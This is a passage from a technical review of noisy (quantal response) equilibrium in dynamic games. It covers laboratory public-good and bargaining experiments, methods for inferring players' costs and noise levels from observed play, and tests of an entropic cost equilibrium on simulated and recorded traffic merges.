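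Goeree and Louis defined M equilibrium for finite games. Its natural extension to the gap example would require only that the density be higher wherever the expected cost is lower, which allows a mean gap close to 2.80 or far above it. Simulating traffic requires a specific distribution to draw from, so M equilibrium is more useful for checking whether any quantal response model could fit than for replacing one.

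### Experiments in which a stock carries over

Laboratory games with a changing state are much rarer. *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups of three or five students built up a shared stock $g$. In each period, every player divided an endowment between private consumption and investment in the stock, which paid each of them $4\sqrt g$. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.75, which acts as a discount factor. Players could take their share of the stock back out in the reversible treatment but not in the irreversible one.

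Battaglini and colleagues compared the results with an exact stationary equilibrium, in which investment depends only on the stock. For groups of three:

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium stock after ten periods | 7 | 44 |
| Observed median in periods 9 to 11 | 16 | 306 |
| Stock that maximises the group's total payoff | 576 | 576 |

The equilibrium correctly predicts that irreversibility raises the stock, but players in both treatments initially invested far more than predicted. Where investment was reversible, they later withdrew most of the excess.

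Noise could produce this pattern. In the irreversible game, equilibrium investment is zero once the stock reaches 64, and players cannot invest less than zero, so every later error adds to the stock permanently. Players also lose little from these errors. At a stock of 100, an extra unit of investment costs a player 1 and returns 0.8 over the rest of the game if nobody else reacts. Completely random investment would average 10 per player and bring the stock to 300 after ten periods, almost exactly the observed level.

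Several findings suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Random choice in the reversible game would settle at a stock of about 60 rather than 16. Players invested more when their group had invested more in the previous period, even after allowing for the current stock, which suggests that they were rewarding and punishing each other in ways a stationary policy excludes. In the irreversible game, stocks grew larger as players gained experience over ten matches, whereas experience should reduce errors.

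Battaglini and colleagues also ran a one-period version of the reversible game, in which they added the equilibrium value of the remaining stock to the payoffs. If players in the full game respond only to the stock, they should invest the same in both versions. They did at intermediate stocks, but groups of three invested more in the full game when the stock was either 0 or 25 and above. Battaglini and colleagues see this as a possible sign of history-dependent play. Noise complicates that interpretation, because a player who expects later errors places a different value on the remaining stock than the one built into the payoffs.

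The design is still useful for testing noisy equilibria. When the experimenter fixes the continuation value, the errors and entropy versions give the same prediction in the one-period game, so any difference between them must appear in the full game. *Static and Dynamic Underinvestment* (Agranov, Fréchette and colleagues, 2016) uses two periods for a related purpose, to separate the inefficiency of a one-shot decision from the extra inefficiency that arises because today's choice affects tomorrow.

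Voting on a shared stock provides more direct evidence of graded choice. In Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), *Legislative Bargaining and the Dynamics of Public Investment*, committees voted on proposals to invest in a public good or pay money to members. In the corrected estimates for majority voting, the log odds of a yes vote rose by 0.08 for each unit by which the proposal's expected value, including its future effects, exceeded that of the status quo, which corresponds to a logit temperature of 12.5 units. Members also weighted payments to themselves beyond what those payments added to expected value, so payoff-based noise does not fully explain their votes. The expected values also came from an exact equilibrium rather than one in which players foresee each other's errors.

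Battaglini and Palfrey computed a full dynamic logit equilibrium in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics* (2006). In their game, three people repeatedly divide 60 units by majority vote, and each division remains in force until a majority accepts a new proposal. The state is the current division, not a stock. To solve the game, Battaglini and Palfrey allowed only multiples of 5, which leaves 91 possible divisions. They started from completely random choice, where the solution is known, and lowered the temperature in small steps, using each solution as the starting guess for the next.

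They mainly wanted to find the exact equilibrium at the end of this path. When payoffs are linear in money, one member takes nearly everything in each period of that equilibrium, but the participants often divided the money evenly. Battaglini and Palfrey explain the even splits by assuming diminishing returns to money, which make players wary of an unequal status quo. The example shows how easily assumptions about payoffs and assumptions about noise can explain the same behavior.

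The same method would work for the public good. In the irreversible game, if the stock and investments are whole numbers and the stock is capped at 600, each player in a group of three has at most 21 possible investments at each of the 601 stock levels. A finer grid would then show whether rounding affects the prediction.

There is very little direct laboratory evidence on noisy equilibrium in continuous-state dynamic games. The motor experiments have continuous actions, but the state resets on every trial. In more than 77% of trials, players ended within a tenth of the workspace's width of where they had started, so there was little strategic adjustment during the trial. The stock experiments have a state that carries over, but their analysis relies on exact equilibria or coarse grids. None of these experiments scales up all payoffs to test whether the spread of actions shrinks, or adds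 poor options to a later stage to test whether people avoid that stage. A two-step version of the gap game, with robot handles and two levels of pay, could test both.

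## Recovering costs and noise levels from observed play

An *inverse game* is the problem of inferring players' costs, and perhaps their temperature, from observed play. Experimenters know the payoffs in a laboratory game because they set them, but they have to infer how much a driver dislikes hard braking from how the driver behaves. Mehr and colleagues designed the entropic cost equilibrium mainly for solving inverse games.

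Noise in the model makes costs easier to recover. Suppose some candidate costs imply that the follower brakes at exactly 1.00 metre per second squared, but the recorded value is 1.02. If the model puts all its probability on one action, the recorded value has zero probability under these costs and almost any others, so a modeller cannot use likelihood to choose between them. If the model instead gives braking a normal distribution with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.5, 1.02 is close to the most likely action, and costs that put the mean at 3 fit far worse.

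Exact optimisation also allows the useless answer that all costs are zero, which is consistent with any recording because every action is then optimal. Under logit choice, zero costs predict uniformly random driving, which real recordings quickly rule out.

### Matching average features

Mehr and colleagues assume that each player's cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as closeness to other cars or the size of an acceleration:

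$$c^i(s,a)=\omega^{i\top}\phi^i(s,a).$$

The modeller chooses the features $\phi^i$ and has to find the weights $\omega^i$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Average each feature over the recordings.
2. Guess the weights, solve for the noisy equilibrium with the iterative linear-quadratic method, and draw sample trajectories from it.
3. Average one player's features over the samples and update that player's weights by
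$$\omega^i\leftarrow\omega^i-\eta\,\big(\text{recorded average of }\phi^i-\text{simulated average of }\phi^i\big),$$
where $\eta$ is a step size.
4. Solve the game again with the new weights and update the next player.
5. Continue until the recorded and simulated averages agree for everyone.

If simulated followers brake harder than real ones, the update raises the weight on hard braking. For example, if a single driver's cost is $\omega a^2/2$ and $\tau=1$, the acceleration $a$ has variance $1/\omega$. When recorded accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.5, the feature $a^2/2$ averages 0.125. At $\omega=2$ the simulated average is 0.25, so with $\eta=4$ the weight rises to 2.5, then to 2.8, and approaches 4, where the two averages agree.

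The solver's weaknesses carry over to this procedure. If the merging car goes first in half the recordings and second in the rest, but the solver finds only one of these outcomes, the procedure can match the average features only by distorting the weights.

### Likelihood with one player and with several

For one player, the update has a firm justification. In the entropy version with deterministic motion, the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{-\omega^\top\phi(\text{path})/\tau}$, where $\phi(\text{path})$ adds up the features along the path. Differentiating its logarithm gives

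$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\omega}\log P(\text{path})=-\frac1\tau\Big(\phi(\text{path})-\mathbb E_\omega[\phi]\Big).$$

The update therefore moves the weights in the direction that raises the probability of the recordings fastest. With random disturbances, this holds on average. It generally doesn't hold for the errors version, but it does in the linear-quadratic approximation that Mehr and colleagues compute, where the two versions agree.

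For several players, they argue that if everyone else's policy stays fixed, player $i$ faces a one-player problem and the same justification applies. But the next step solves the game again, which changes the other players' policies. Player 1's weights therefore also affect the probability of player 2's recorded actions, and the update ignores this effect.

A one-shot game shows how the update differs from maximizing the joint log-likelihood. Let each driver's cost be $\tfrac12(a^i)^2-\omega^ia^i-k\,a^1a^2$, with $\tau=1$. Each driver's mean action is then $\omega^i$ plus $k$ times the other's mean. With $k=0.5$ and both weights at 1, both means are 2. Suppose the recorded averages are 2 for driver 1 and 3 for driver 2. The update doesn't change driver 1's weight, because driver 1's average already matches. The joint log-likelihood, however, rises at a rate of 2/3 per recording as that weight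 increases, because driver 2 would respond by accelerating more. Although their steps differ, both methods reach the same weights here, 0.5 for driver 1 and 2 for driver 2.

With $k=2$, matching features can fail altogether. If both weights equal $\omega$, the equilibrium means are both $-\omega$. Suppose the recorded averages are −1.1, so the correct weights are 1.1, and the search starts at 1. The simulated averages of −1 are too high, so the update lowers the weights, which raises the averages further. Smaller steps do not help because the direction is wrong. Following the joint likelihood instead leads to 1.1. This failure requires each driver to react more than one for one to the other, which is extreme. Mehr and colleagues do not prove that their procedure converges, so a user should check that the gap between recorded and simulated features shrinks.

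### Why behaviour does not reveal the temperature

Scaling a player's costs and temperature by the same factor leaves the logit rule unchanged, so no amount of behavioural data can separate the two. In an LQG game, for example, the covariance of the actions is $\tau M^{-1}$, so we can estimate $M/\tau$ from recorded play but not $M$ or $\tau$ alone.

Mehr and colleagues fix every temperature at 1. This does not make predictions less accurate, but it expresses each driver's weights relative to that driver's own noise level. If the follower's weight on closeness is twice the merging driver's, the follower may care more about closeness or may drive less randomly. Only the ratios between one driver's weights can be compared across drivers.

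Knowing one cost in outside units, such as money, would fix the scale. Capra and colleagues could report a temperature of 8.3 cents for the traveller's dilemma because they paid people in cents. If drivers also chose between a free lane and a toll lane, the toll would fix the scale in money.

An estimated noise level also includes any variation in behaviour that the cost features leave out. Suppose half the drivers brake at 0.5 on average and half at 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A modeller who treats them as one kind of driver finds a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and therefore estimates twice the true temperature, or half the true weights if the temperature is fixed.

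Two cost functions that differ by an additive term can also produce the same behaviour. In an infinite-horizon discounted game, for any bounded function $h$ of the state, adding $h(s)-\beta\,\mathbb E[h(s')]$ to a player's cost at every step changes the expected discounted total only by $h$ of the starting state. The player's behaviour therefore stays the same at every temperature. To recover a unique cost function, the modeller has to choose features that rule out such additions.

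### Reading payoffs from choice frequencies

For games with finitely many actions, there is a way to recover payoffs without solving for an equilibrium. Liao and colleagues use it for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose a thief robs one of two shops and a guard watches one. The thief gains $A$ from shop A, or $B$ from shop B, if the guard is at the other shop, and the guard loses the same amount. Over many nights, the thief goes to shop A 51% of the time and the guard watches it 74% of the time. Under the logit rule, the log odds of each choice equal the difference in expected payoff divided by $\tau$:

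$$0.26A-0.74B=\tau\log\frac{0.51}{0.49},\qquad 0.51A-0.49B=\tau\log\frac{0.74}{0.26}.$$

These equations are linear in the payoffs, and their solution is $A\approx3\tau$ and $B\approx\tau$. Under a Nash model, the guard's frequencies would imply that shop A is 2.8 times as valuable as shop B, while the thief's would imply that the two are almost equally valuable.

Two players with $m$ and $n$ actions provide $m+n-2$ such equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for a payoff table with 100 entries, so the modeller must again describe payoffs with a few weighted features. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when enough of the equations are independent to determine them all, a requirement they call the *rank condition*. When it fails, they construct a set of weights that contains every feasible solution with high probability. They treat the temperature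 as known.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses the same equations when the temperature $\tau$ is unknown. It first solves for the weights divided by $\tau$, then separates the weights from $\tau$ by assuming their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is known. In the shop example, if this size is 6.3, then $\tau=2$ and the shops are worth 6 and 2. The paper proves that the answer is unique when the rank condition holds and play is not uniform. The second requirement is redundant, because under the rank condition uniform play would imply all the weights are zero.

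If the rank condition fails, the temperature is not uniquely determined even when the size of the weights is known. In symmetric matching pennies, for instance, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability at every temperature and for any stakes, so neither the temperature nor the stakes can be inferred from their behaviour.

Virk and colleagues tested the method on simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights of total size 1, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations:

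| What the modeller assumes | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights is 1 | 0.12 |
| Temperature is 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Temperature is 1 | 0.50 |
| Temperature is 4 | 1.04 |

The estimated weights are proportional to the assumed temperature, so halving or doubling it produces errors of 0.5 or 1.0 even with perfect data. The paper presents the last two rows as evidence that a method with an assumed temperature is unreliable, but all four rows use the same estimate of the weights' relative sizes. The paper's method assumes the overall size of the weights instead of the temperature. If the assumed size is five times too large, the estimated temperature is also five times too high. The relative weights remain correct, and they are enough to predict behaviour in the same game.

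Both papers also cover dynamic zero-sum games. The modeller estimates each player's choice probabilities in every state and solves the linear equations for the total payoff of each pair of actions. Subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state then gives the immediate payoff. In a simulated game with eight states, Virk and colleagues found that estimating the transition probabilities from the same data barely increased the error.

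Estimating probabilities from frequencies causes two practical difficulties. The equations contain logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. An action with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 observations, which would make its estimated probability zero. The frequency method also needs repeated visits to every state, but two merges almost never pass through exactly the same positions and speeds. Liao and colleagues also consider fitting a formula for the policy across all states, and a model of merging would need this approach.

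The same approach could work for games that are not zero-sum, because the observed frequencies stand in for the equilibrium even if the game has several. But each player's costs would then have to be estimated from that player's own choices. If the guard's losses differed from the thief's gains, the thief's choices would provide one equation for two unknown values.

Economists have long used such two-step methods. Blevins describes how economists extended them from single decision makers to games with many firms, and also treats the rate at which players make decisions as unknown. Using data on bus engine replacement, Blevins finds that letting this rate vary can avoid bias in the estimated costs. A similar problem arises in studies of driving, because the estimated temperature depends on how often the model lets a driver choose a new action.

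### The Haile objection

All these estimates rely on the logit rule. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) show that QRE with unrestricted payoff shocks can fit any behaviour in a one-shot game. Since known payoffs then do not restrict behaviour, they conclude that behaviour in a single game contains no information about unknown payoffs. With suitable shocks, the thief and guard's frequencies would be equally consistent with shop B being the valuable one.

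Giving every action's shock the same distribution does not guarantee that the player chooses better actions more often. Suppose one action pays 1 more than another. Let the better action's shock $\xi$ be uniform between −10 and 10, and let the worse action's shock be $\xi+2$, or $\xi-18$ if $\xi+2$ would exceed 10. Both shocks are then uniform between −10 and 10. Whenever $\xi$ is below 8, the worse action's shock is 2 higher, which outweighs the payoff difference of 1, so the player chooses the worse action 90% of the time.

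Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied by restricting the response function directly, as described earlier. In a matching pennies game where one of the row player's payoffs is 9 instead of 1, every regular QRE lies in a region covering one sixth of the possible outcomes.

The key restriction, that better actions are more likely to be chosen, can fail under shocks that do not look contrived. Goeree and colleagues consider three actions with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal shocks with variance 10 for the worst action and 0.01 for the others. The player almost never chooses the middle action but often chooses the worst. They put the worst action's probability at about one half, but these variances give 26%. Drivers could behave this way if they had strong unrecorded reasons for one manoeuvre, such as needing to reach an exit.

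*S Equilibrium* (2023) raises the related concern that researchers choose the response function after seeing the data and do not count how many outcomes they could have fitted. It cites Goeree and Louis's result that the outcomes of all regular QRE together form an M equilibrium set. A single logit temperature is much more restrictive. Haile and colleagues note that logit equilibria generally lie on curves, even when each player has three actions and the space of possible outcomes has four dimensions.

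They recommend testing QRE by comparing behaviour across games while assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same. If a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to the next, QRE under this assumption predicts that the total probability of the top action, of the top two, and so on, will not fall. For example, if a longer ramp raises the expected payoff of waiting most, coasting less and accelerating least, QRE predicts that drivers will wait at least as often as before, and that the combined frequency of waiting and coasting will not fall.

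A dynamic game provides many such comparisons, because players face a different choice in each state. The same weights and shock distribution must fit all of them, so recordings of merging can contradict a logit model in a way that data from a single matrix game may not. The test is weaker if the modeller lets the noise vary freely between states or adds features until the model fits.

### Tests of the entropic cost equilibrium

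Mehr and colleagues first tested their procedure on 200 simulated trajectories of two or three agents moving to goals without colliding. The agents' costs depended on distance from a straight path, closeness to others, and effort. The trajectories came from the approximate entropic cost equilibrium itself, so the test measures how well the procedure recovers its own model.

The baseline, continuous inverse optimal control, fits one agent at a time and treats the others as moving obstacles. Mehr and colleagues solved the game from new starting positions using each method's estimated costs, and compared the distribution of each feature with the one that the true costs produce. In the first two-agent task, the KL divergence for agent 1's path feature was 0.054 with their method and 1.701 with the baseline. Their method had the lower divergence in 27 of the 30 reported comparisons. The other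 three were for effort in one three-agent task, where the agents' divergences were 0.054, 0.039 and 0.022 with the baseline and 0.063, 0.144 and 0.066 with their method.

Ignoring other players' reactions can bias the estimated costs. Suppose a driver gains 1 for each metre of advance $a$, and loses $\tfrac{\omega}2x^2$ for intruding $x$ metres into another car's space. The other car gives way by half of any advance, so $x=a/2$. With $\omega=4$, the best advance is 1 metre and the intrusion is 0.5 metres. If an estimation method treats the other car's recorded path as fixed, one more metre of advance would add a full metre of intrusion. The observed advance is then optimal only if $\omega=2$, half the true value.

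The simulations are consistent with this kind of bias. Agents with the baseline's costs finished closer to their goals than agents with the true costs, for example at a distance of 0.14 instead of 0.21, as would be expected if the baseline's costs put too little weight on keeping clear of other agents. Part of the gap may arise because Mehr and colleagues cut the trajectories into shorter pieces for the baseline to keep its computing time manageable.

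The second test used the 87 recorded merges from the Chinese on-ramp. The true costs are unknown there, so Mehr and colleagues simulated each merge ten times and measured the distance from the recorded positions over five seconds. Their method had a clearly smaller position error than the baseline. Its error was about the same as that of the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following formula whose parameters they had fitted to the same merges. They also compared average speeds and distances:

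| | Recorded | Entropic cost equilibrium | Car-following model | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car's speed (m/s) | 3.27 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.95 |
| Follower's speed (m/s) | 2.89 | 2.59 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Merging car to leader (m) | 7.77 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 8.04 |
| Merging car to follower (m) | 7.45 | 8.72 | 6.84 | 7.01 |

The equilibrium model matched both speeds best, but the baseline was closer on both distances. The two players together determine only one of these distances, the one between the merging car and the follower. The equilibrium model made it 1.27 metres too large, while the baseline was off by 0.44 metres. Mehr and colleagues suggest that distances are more uncertain than speeds, but this is still a weak result for a model whose main advantage should be describing interaction. Mehr and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of merges for testing, so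 the errors may be larger on new recordings.

A small position error does not show that the drivers were at an equilibrium, because the procedure fits the weights to make an equilibrium resemble the recordings. A stronger test would estimate the merging driver's weights from merges in front of cars, then predict merges in front of lorries by changing only the follower's costs and physics. If merging drivers respond to what followers will do, the same weights should predict both kinds of merge.

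The tests also cannot show that noisy equilibrium is better than Nash equilibrium for inferring costs, because neither test includes an inverse game built on Nash equilibrium. The baseline leaves out the game and the other players' reactions, so its larger errors are evidence for modelling the interaction, which a Nash model also does. Position errors would be a poor way to compare the two equilibria, because the linear-quadratic approximation gives both the same mean path for the same weights.

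The traffic simulations of Pham and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. Their noisy model fitted recorded actions better than a perfectly rational one, but they compared simulators and did not test whether either approach recovers the drivers' true costs.

A fair comparison would also give the Nash model an error term, such as a normal distribution of fixed width around each Nash action, and score both models by the probability they assign to new recordings. The entropic cost equilibrium would score higher only if the recorded drivers' actions vary less where mistakes raise their cost more.
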